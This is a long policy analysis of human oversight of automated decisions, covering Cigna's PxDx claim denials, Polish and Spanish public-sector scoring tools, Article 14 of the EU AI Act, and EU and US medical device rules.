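Van Terheyden's refusal letter carried a doctor's signature but did not show how long the doctor had spent on the case. An appeal wouldn't have revealed that either, since it deals with whether the test was necessary. Few people appeal. Cigna estimated the appeal rate at 5 per cent of PxDx denials, while the plaintiffs put it at about 0.2 per cent of policyholders, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

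Even so, the law did not clearly permit shallow reviews. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were truly rubber-stamping the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but the company's lawyers approved it. If only a missing approval gets anyone into trouble, then, that is mostly because of how the law is enforced. Regulators can see whether a signature is missing, but outsiders learned of the 1.2 seconds only because reporters obtained internal documents.

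Drozd's order makes cursory approvals somewhat riskier for insurers. An insurer that relies on its doctors' signatures may now have to hand over the records behind them, and Cigna has already turned over nearly 2.1 million pages. But a lawsuit that takes more than four years to reach trial is a poor way to supervise a process that can issue 150,000 denials a month.

Managers also seem to have valued speed. According to ProPublica, Cigna gave each medical director a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims. Even if that is true, a doctor whose employer counts cleared cases has a reason to work quickly, and denying the claim was the quick way to clear a PxDx case.

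A blanket duty to review doesn't always lead to rubber-stamping. The EU's passenger-data analysts reject about four in five of the matches they must review. Their software flags few enough passengers to keep the workload manageable, and approving a false match presumably causes problems for the police who have to act on it. Cigna's case differs in both the number of reviews and the consequences of a careless one.

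### Public offices in Poland and Spain

Profit may explain what happened at Cigna, but Poland's public employment offices had no profits to protect. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that all of them had to use the profiling tool for job seekers. A member of staff interviewed each job seeker at a computer, and the software scored every answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

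Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to research published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons they gave included lack of time, fear of repercussions from their superiors, and a belief that the computer was objective. More staff would have addressed only the lack of time. It would not have helped an adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides, as the EDPS says some managers did.

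Advisers also had little basis for disagreement. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Polish legislation established the three profiles, but only the software contained the rules for assigning people to them. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the law and the algorithm, which an adviser could hardly have spotted during an interview.

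*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?", 2021), a statistical re-examination of the tool, found that it fell short of basic standards in the quality of its data and in the choice and use of its statistical model. Staff therefore can't have agreed with it so often simply because it was excellent, and the low override rate is more worrying than it would be for a well-tested system. But an adviser who disliked a likely result could also have entered the answers differently during the interview, and the records would then have shown agreement.

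In Spain, police officers accepted VioGén's domestic violence risk scores in 95 per cent of cases. They could raise a score but not lower it, so that figure includes any cases in which they thought the score was too high. The New York Times reported in 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 women killed by partners after a VioGén assessment, 55 had received a score of negligible or low risk, which officers could have raised. The review covered only killings, so it can't show how often low scores were wrong, or whether a careful officer would have noticed the danger. The external audit that drew attention to the 95 per cent figure was done without the police's cooperation, so it provides little evidence about why officers agreed with the scores.

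| System | Share of outputs that reviewers changed or rejected | What else could affect the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU passenger-data matches, 2019 | About 81% | Some false matches are easy to spot |
| VioGén risk scores | About 5% | Officers could raise scores but not lower them |
| Polish job-seeker profiles | Under 1% | Staff entered the answers behind the profile |
| Cigna's PxDx denials | Not public | Medical directors reportedly saw no patient records |

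### Profit, trust and fear

The Polish case suggests that override rates can be low without a profit motive, but profit may still have been a factor at Cigna. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". Cigna replies that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and to their staff. Yet a company that keeps employers' costs down will find it easier to win their business, so it can benefit without keeping the savings itself.

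Automation bias is a better explanation for Poland, where staff thought the computer was objective, than for Cigna. It involves giving the software's recommendation too much credit when weighing it, and a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has no time to weigh anything. Fear of contradicting the system also fits Poland well. Advisers who accepted the profile could blame the computer if it was wrong, while those who changed it took on the risk themselves and might annoy their manager.

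The effect of relaxing the duty would depend on which explanation is right. If the cause is a blanket duty combined with too few reviewers, letting officials skip low-risk cases should lead them to examine the others more thoroughly. If the cause is profit, a company would probably use its new freedom to employ fewer reviewers. If it is fear, officials would keep agreeing with the computer in the cases they still reviewed. Britain's looser rules on automated decisions could provide a test, but only if organisations recorded what their reviewers did before and after the change.

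### What would happen without the duty

People who blame the duty sometimes compare a hurried reviewer with a careful one, when the realistic alternative may be no reviewer. Without a legal requirement or a promise in its plans, Cigna would have had little reason to involve a doctor in a $350 refusal. The company's own comparison is with Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. It says that Medicare's administrators refuse claims with the wrong diagnosis code automatically and give the physician no chance to discuss the refusal with another doctor. (ProPublica notes that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject them on medical grounds.)

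Most of what remains of the Cigna plaintiffs' case also rests on duties about who decides. One surviving claim depends on the plans' promise that a medical director would decide, and the other on California's requirement that a licensed professional do so. Drozd dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. They can still challenge how Cigna made its decisions without first proving that each decision was wrong.

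That is valuable where the right answer is debatable, as it often is with medical necessity, but it is limited as a remedy. The order confirms that the plaintiffs may seek an injunction making Cigna change its process. A new process wouldn't by itself get anyone's old bill paid, though, and a doctor who examined the same claims properly might refuse many of them again.

### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks such duties do more harm than this suggests. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also found that because the policies rely on this oversight anyway, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the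 results.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm to make a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it. Before the system decided any claims, the benefits office would have to test whether five officials can catch errors in 1,000 drafts a day.

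Green writes about governments, but the argument also fits Cigna's defence well. When accused of letting software make medical decisions, the company answered that its medical directors signed them. It was using signatures that may have involved no examination as a reason to regard the whole process as lawful.

But the case also supports a reply to Green. Drozd didn't accept the signature as sufficient, and used the requirement of a human decision to let the case proceed. Whether a duty legitimises a bad system therefore depends partly on whether courts and regulators examine how the approval was given. Green could answer that they rarely do, and the years PxDx ran before anyone sued support that. It is harder to show that oversight policies lead governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, since that requires knowing what they would have done without the policies. Green's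 alternative could also become a formality if agencies learned to produce impressive justifications that nobody had time to read.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car built to crumple in a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them badly prepared to take over.

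Htin's "liability sponge" is much the same idea. An official with 1.8 minutes per draft could easily become one, since a wrong refusal will carry the official's name, not that of whoever set the staffing. Blame has so far fallen differently at Cigna, where ProPublica named individual medical directors and the number of claims they had denied, but the plaintiffs sued the company.

One objection to Elish is that reviewers are sometimes at fault. A doctor who signs 121,000 refusals in two months has a professional licence and could decline to sign, even if it meant losing the job. If the law excused every reviewer who worked under pressure, reviewers would lose one of their few personal reasons to resist that pressure. It seems fair to hold individuals responsible for how they used the time they had, and employers responsible for how much time they allowed. Elish's examples are also well-known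 accidents, so they show how blame can shift but not how often it does.

### How to tell whether anyone looked

In a real review, the reviewer would have rejected the output if it had been wrong. The usual records aren't good at revealing this.

Review time can show that a proper examination was impossible, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But an average can mislead, especially when reviewers work in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 denials takes a minute. If all 50 involved the same test and the same mismatched code, a doctor could perhaps read the coverage policy once and apply it to every claim. That might be a real check of the codes, though not a review of 50 patients' circumstances. Long review times prove even less, because people whose minds wander can also be slow. A log of which documents the reviewer opened would be more useful than review times.

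An office cannot tell from the override rate alone how well its officials are reviewing drafts. If a better system made errors in only 0.5 per cent of the benefits office's drafts, an official who spent six minutes on each would correct about four in every 1,000, well below the one in 100 that looks suspicious in Poland. With the present system, an official who rejected 50 drafts in 1,000 at random would match the 5 per cent in Spain, yet would catch on average only one of the 20 errors. To interpret an override rate, an office needs an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong and a check of whether the overrides were correct.

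Seeded errors are a more direct test, and a few are enough to detect someone who isn't reading at all. Suppose the office plants five drafts whose errors are about as easy to find as real ones. On the invented curve from the earlier example, an official who spends 1.8 minutes on each draft would miss all five errors only about 2 per cent of the time, and one who spends six minutes would almost never miss them all. Missing all five is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping, or of reviews too short to catch much. The office would have to withdraw the planted drafts before any claimant received a false refusal.

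The choice of planted error determines what the test can reveal. At Cigna, a tester could plant a proposed denial for a mismatched code where the patient's file clearly shows that the medical test was necessary. If medical directors can't see the file, as former employees told ProPublica, they will approve the denial however long they look at it. The fault would then lie in what Cigna gives its doctors to review, and slowing them down wouldn't fix it.

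## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is largely about giving people the means to notice when a computer is wrong, which Cigna's medical directors reportedly lacked. It requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that people can effectively oversee, but it generally doesn't require a person to approve each output. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14.

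### An ability to intervene

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The risks covered include those from intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight therefore supplements good design, and a provider can't excuse a badly built benefits system by saying that officials will correct it.

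Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. At the benefits office, the software company could display the claimant's payslips next to the income the system calculated. It could also tell the office to have a second official read each refusal.

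Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- to remain aware of automation bias
- to interpret its output correctly
- to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
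- to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

The fourth ability may not require someone to see every output. An official can't override a refusal they don't know about, but the paragraph also mentions reversing an output, which an official can do after a decision has taken effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, similarly concludes that an overseer under Article 14 can step in without taking part in each decision. It adds that a person who rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and that well-designed monitoring may protect people better.

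That depends on what the monitoring can detect. An official watching the benefits system's totals would notice if refusals doubled overnight, but one misread payslip would hardly change the totals. Where a mistake would do serious harm before anyone could reverse it, "commensurate" measures might well have to include a check before the decision takes effect.

Late intervention is riskier with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes oversight that anticipates what an agent may do as well as reacting to what it has done. It argues that Article 14 obliges providers to design for both if reacting alone isn't effective enough.

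### Two levels of tiering

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so the first level of tiering is whether a system is classified as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, policing and public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

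The benefits office's system is on the Annex III list because it assesses who qualifies for public assistance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the same whether or not a person is involved. The provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by having an official approve every draft, even if that official has plenty of time and full power to overturn the output.

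Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some Annex III systems. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people can't qualify. The type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but adding a reviewer isn't enough by itself.

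For example, software that only shows officials the relevant legal provisions could count as preparatory under the draft, but software that recommends a decision on a particular claim could not. The provider could not get around this by splitting the benefits system into modules that look harmless on their own, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influenced the decision.

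Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this exemption, since automation bias can give a system that "supports" a decision a lot of influence over it. Providers also decide for themselves whether they qualify, and no regulator checks beforehand. The draft guidelines narrow the gap by interpreting the conditions strictly. For instance, a tool that labels evidence "useful" or "less useful" is unlikely to count as performing a narrow procedural task. Providers must document and register their use of the exemption. Authorities can later reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but only if someone notices the misclassification.

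The second level is the choice of oversight measures for a high-risk system. Here Article 14 refers to the risks of the system and doesn't require anyone to sort its individual outputs. The benefits office could check some kinds of draft more closely than others or examine every draft, as long as the oversight is effective and proportionate. Other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, may give the office reason to review more.

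The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. No final version had appeared by early December. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and those would be the natural place to explain how much oversight is enough.

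### Two people for one identification

Although the Act's duties are tiered, paragraph 5 of Article 14 imposes a blanket duty on remote biometric identification, in which a system compares someone's face, voice, gait or similar features with a database to find out who they are, without their active involvement. A deployer may not take any action or decision based on the result "unless that identification has been separately verified and confirmed" by at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty applies regardless of the system's confidence score or how little harm a mistake would do.

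The two-person rule can also apply to private companies. The examples in the draft guidelines include a stadium that compares images from its ceiling cameras with a database after an incident, and a broadcaster that searches its archive for the faces of public figures. The Act doesn't specify whether labelling an old clip counts as an action. If it does, the broadcaster would need two people to confirm each identification. If each reviewer spent one minute on each, 10,000 identifications would take 333 hours of work in total.

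By contrast, the draft excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that checks visitors against a list of banned people, because visitors actively step in front of it to get in. If that camera misidentifies someone, paragraph 5 does not require anyone to verify the match. The duty therefore depends on how the system captures a face, which is at best a rough guide to the harm a mistake would do.

The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Yet a false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Police searching for a missing child may have good reason not to wait for a second reviewer, but legislators could have allowed the second check to follow soon afterwards.

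The Act takes roughly that approach to another safeguard. When police use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect or convicted offender, they must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. The authorisation covers the use of the system and doesn't confirm that any particular match is right.

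The two-person rule doubles the reviewing time if both people check everything. Suppose the stadium's system proposes 200 identifications after crowd trouble, 40 right and 160 wrong. Each person takes three minutes to check an identification, accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 10 per cent of the right ones. These figures are invented, and the table treats the two people's mistakes as independent when both check the same identification.

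| Arrangement | Reviewer time | Wrong identifications accepted | Right identifications rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person checks all 200 | 10 hours | 16 | 4 |
| Two people each check all 200 | 20 hours | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| The second checks only the 52 that the first confirmed | 12.6 hours | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| The second signs those 52 without looking | 10 hours | 16 | 4 |

If each person checks for six hours a day, the second arrangement would occupy four people for most of a day. The third takes much less time because one rejection is enough to stop the operator from acting. In both arrangements, two real checks reduce false accusations tenfold but let more offenders go unidentified. That trade-off is sensible if the operator plans to ban people from the stadium, but less clearly so if the operator is searching for a missing person.

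Under the third arrangement, the second reviewer also knows that a colleague has already accepted each identification. This could easily weaken the second check. Sánchez's review suggests that a person's wrong advice can mislead as much as a machine's. To make the second reviewer judge each identification, the operator could hide the first result and mix in 52 of the rejected ones, which would bring the total to 15.2 hours.

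Even reviewers who can't see each other's answers may make the same mistakes. Face recognition picks out people who look alike, and a resemblance that fools one reviewer may also fool another. If all 16 wrong identifications the first reviewer accepted involved close lookalikes, the second might accept most of them too. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as ticket records showing whether the identified person was at the stadium, would help more.

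Paragraph 5 doesn't specify what evidence the reviewers must use. "Separately" could mean only that each person records their own decision. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system and suggests that recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a log would show that two people approved the identification, but it would be the same for the cases in the third and fourth rows of the table.

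### What the deployer must do

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, while Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance can meet the monitoring duty by following those rules.

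Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a number of staff, a time per case or a maximum volume. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The EU's directive on platform work, by contrast, requires companies to have enough staff for oversight.

This omission matters because lack of time is one of three common reasons why human involvement makes no difference to a decision, according to *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025). The other two are poor training and a lack of authority to overrule the system. Article 26 mentions training and authority, but time is covered only if it counts as "necessary support". A regulator could plausibly argue that an official with 1.8 minutes for a six-minute check lacks such support. The office could reply that it is free to organise its own resources,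 and the text contains no figure that either side could rely on.

Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the Act for leaving out organisational oversight and the duration of human oversight. They say it treats the deployer as merely carrying out measures the provider chose, although the provider knows less about the setting. They argue that the deployer's freedom to organise its resources creates a duty to identify and test what its overseers have to do. This would be useful for the benefits office, but it is an interpretation that Article 26 does not state.

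The software company's instructions could still make a workload limit binding. If the company limited each official to 60 drafts a day, the most that one can check properly, Article 14(3) would let it present the limit as an oversight measure, and Article 26(1) would require the office to follow it. But customers would then need 17 officials to review 1,000 drafts a day, and a competitor could make its product look cheaper to run by leaving the limit out.

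Technical standards are another possible source of numbers. European standards bodies are drafting harmonised standards, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, and the International Organization for Standardization is working on guidelines for human oversight. No published account of these drafts appears to mention a staffing ratio, a minimum review time or a maximum volume, though outsiders may find it hard to check whether the drafts contain them. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published on 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked for more openness about how the standards are developed.

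Review tasks differ too much for a single number to suit all high-risk systems, but a standard could require each provider to measure how long a proper review takes, and each deployer to show that it has enough hours for the volume it expects. This would give the V × L ≤ C condition legal form. Organisations could still choose their own methods, but they could no longer avoid doing the calculation.

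### Being aware of automation bias

Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. They find little in the Act's history to explain why lawmakers named only automation bias. People can also trust a system too little, a bias psychologists call algorithm aversion. A provider trying to avoid breaching Article 14 might display so many doubts about its system's output that reviewers overrule correct decisions.

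The bigger problem is that the duty falls mainly on the wrong party, the provider. A provider can design a screen that discourages over-reliance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for checking recruitment systems, such as whether a system offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case. But the provider doesn't decide how many cases a recruiter must review in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that workload, training and the working environment also affect automation bias. The deployer controls those factors.

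Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to address automation bias, since the "competence" and "support" that Article 26 requires make sense only in light of the role Article 14 gives overseers. This is persuasive, but it may not go far enough. Article 14's wording requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, so a provider might just add a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they would have providers take measures that make over-reliance less likely.

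The Pakistani trial of ChatGPT supports them, since planted errors misled doctors despite their training. Awareness helps even less when officials have no time to check, because they may already know that they should open the payslips.

Enforcement would also be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval doesn't prove bias, since careful people also make mistakes. A court would need a pattern of decisions or an experiment, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting a review process would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps would mainly be useful as evidence against reviewers who worked as fast as Cigna's allegedly did.

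It can also be unclear what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the promised minimum, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who lets the result stand may be over-relying on the system or may have judged the process fair. Benefit calculations are easier to assess because an official can often work out the right amount from the file.

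Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. That would be better than writing today's uncertain remedies into law, but it would let a provider choose the studies that suit its product unless the standard stated which results count.

### Proving that oversight is effective

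In a chapter published in May 2026, the legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). Fink cautions against assuming that a person in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. Authority and understanding are close to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. Including the working environment is valuable because it gives workload an obvious place in the legal test. An official with full authority and a good understanding of the system may still fail if they have 200 drafts to approve by the end of the day.

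*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to override the system, an ability regulators can't readily observe. Regulators can see that the office appointed an overseer and provided training, but Bauer considers these steps a poor guide to whether the overseer could catch a mistake. The ability may also fade when the system works well, because people get little practice at correcting it.

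Bauer's solution is a financial pledge. A firm that sells AI-produced work with human backup would promise to pay if the work fails. If its reviewers really catch mistakes, it will seldom have to pay, while a firm whose reviewers merely sign would find the same promise expensive. The pledge must be large enough to compensate clients on average, including for failures they can't prove:

pledge ≥ value of the work / probability of proving a failure

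Suppose the work is worth €1,000 and a client can prove eight failures in ten. The pledge must then be at least €1,250. If the client checks the work with software built on the same AI model, the two may share blind spots. If those blind spots hide a quarter of the failures the client could otherwise prove, the client can prove only six in ten, and the minimum pledge rises to about €1,667. The firm must also be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

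Courts may not enforce large pledges, because many legal systems limit agreed damages that greatly exceed the actual loss. A court might enforce one if it saw a legitimate interest in keeping capable reviewers. In Bauer's model, however, courts see that interest only where such pledges already distinguish good firms from bad ones, and the pledges can do so only if courts enforce them. A market can therefore settle into either pattern, and it can get stuck in the stricter one if insurers stop covering AI for long enough, even if they later return.

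A proof checker has confirmed the core of the mathematics, but not the model's assumptions about how courts will behave. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and says that the model's values are calibrated, not estimated from data. The solution also depends on clients being able to choose between firms, and benefit claimants can't move to another office that offers a larger pledge.

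More basically, regulators can test the ability to override even if the paperwork doesn't show it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the benefits office's software has an override button. In an experiment, a regulator could plant 50 errors in the normal queue without telling the officials when. On the invented curve used earlier, officials with 1.8 minutes per draft would catch about 27 of them, and officials with six minutes would catch about 43.

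Bauer is right that procedure is a poor substitute for ability, but too pessimistic about what a regulator could find out. The main obstacle is cost. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require experiments for every high-risk system. Those bodies could start by requiring them for systems that combine serious harm with a large review load, where a checklist is most likely to miss the problem.

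### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply to high-risk systems on the Annex III list, including the benefits office's, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to those covered by the product laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Some existing systems will have longer to comply. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office already using its drafting system could therefore continue for several more years before Article 14 required anyone to show that its five officials can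 effectively oversee it.

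## Medical device rules

Unlike the benefits office's drafting software, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose disease usually has to pass a check by an outside body before it can be sold. This requirement comes from medical device law, which is much older than Article 14 and relies less on the person using the product. Article 14 will add duties for AI in many medical devices from August 2028.

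### Evidence before sale

The United States and the EU both sort medical devices into classes by the harm they could do, and demand more evidence for the higher classes. In the United States, class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, and most class I products need no review before sale. For class II, which includes most AI software that reads scans, the manufacturer usually has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need full FDA approval, which generally requires evidence from clinical trials.

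The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its software rule, as adopted in 2017, a program that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out plans to simplify the device rules and reduce their burden.

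The evidence isn't always strong. An American manufacturer can often sell a class II device without running a clinical trial, and good results on stored scans may not carry over to a hospital with different patients. Still, someone other than the manufacturer reviews the whole system's performance before a doctor has to judge one of its outputs. With one large American exception, manufacturers can't skip this review just because a doctor will check the result.

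### Design first, warnings last

Manufacturers also have to reduce risks in a set order. The order comes from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and EU law makes it binding in Annex I to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). A manufacturer must:

1. eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture
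2. where appropriate, add protective measures, such as alarms, against the risks that remain
3. give users safety information, such as warnings, and train them where appropriate

On a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein, a connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube is safe design, and an alarm that sounds when someone enters a dangerous dose is a protective measure. An instruction in the manual for nurses to double-check the dose is safety information, so it comes last in priority.

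An instruction to check every AI output belongs in the same category as that line in the manual. Software could go beyond an instruction, for example by withholding its measurement of a tumour until the radiologist has entered their own. That is closer to a protective measure, though it still depends on the radiologist measuring carefully.

In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA ranks design changes above revisions to labels or training. Design changes usually work better because users may not have the label to hand and training depends on memory. The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider where people will use the device, including noisy, cluttered or distracting rooms. EU law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error caused by the device's surroundings.

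The FDA wants manufacturers to identify "critical tasks", those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all, and then to test whether representative users can do them. It considers such tests necessary because experts often fail to predict users' mistakes. It also warns that people in early tests may be unrealistically careful or well trained. If a manufacturer relies on doctors to catch its system's mistakes, catching them is plausibly a critical task. A realistic test would then give doctors as many cases an hour as they see at work.

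Following this order would help the benefits office too. Suppose the software company redesigns the application form to prevent half of the day's 20 errors, and adds an automatic comparison with payroll records that stops half of the remaining ten. Officials with 1.8 minutes per draft would then miss about 2.3 errors a day instead of 9.3. The remaining five errors may well be harder to spot, but even if officials missed them all, fewer wrong decisions would reach claimants than before.

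The order means that a manufacturer shouldn't count on a doctor's vigilance to control a risk that better design could remove. Human checks are still useful, since some risks remain after every sensible design change. But the order binds only the manufacturer, and a hospital can still undo the benefits of good design by giving its doctors too many cases.

### The American exemption for decision support

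Congress created the large exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. It covers some clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. Such software is not legally a device, and so escapes the FDA's device rules, if it meets four criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or signals or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
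2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

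Under the fourth criterion, the professional's own judgment can replace the FDA's. The EU AI Act, by contrast, still classes a system as high-risk when a human reviews its output.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the FDA issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling professionals what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. Developers should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways.

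In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. It names the clinical guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient matches their criteria and reports any missing data. The FDA would not regulate it as a device. Another program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but doesn't supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. This program is a device, even though its users are in no hurry, because it doesn't give them enough information to judge its advice.

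Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is verification only if the doctor compares that basis with independent evidence, such as the patient's own records. The criterion also depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a product could qualify even if most doctors accepted its advice without reviewing the basis. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't ask all of them to check whether doctors review the basis.

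### When there is no time to review

According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of its advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias. Software that warns of a stroke or of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore still counts as a device.

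Hospitals can still use such software, but its manufacturer has to follow the device rules, which usually means showing the FDA beforehand that the system works. When a person can't realistically check each output, American law relies more heavily on validating the system. A blanket duty to verify every output would instead require a doctor to sign off on the warning, however little time there was.

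The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a product that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. But the FDA would regulate the product as a device if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. The guidance doesn't explain the difference, but a doctor has less time to think when a patient may have a heart attack today.

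The long-term version isn't technically exempt, because the FDA interprets the third criterion as excluding software that gives a single specific answer instead of several options. Since January, however, the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules where only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can also cover software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but not software that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

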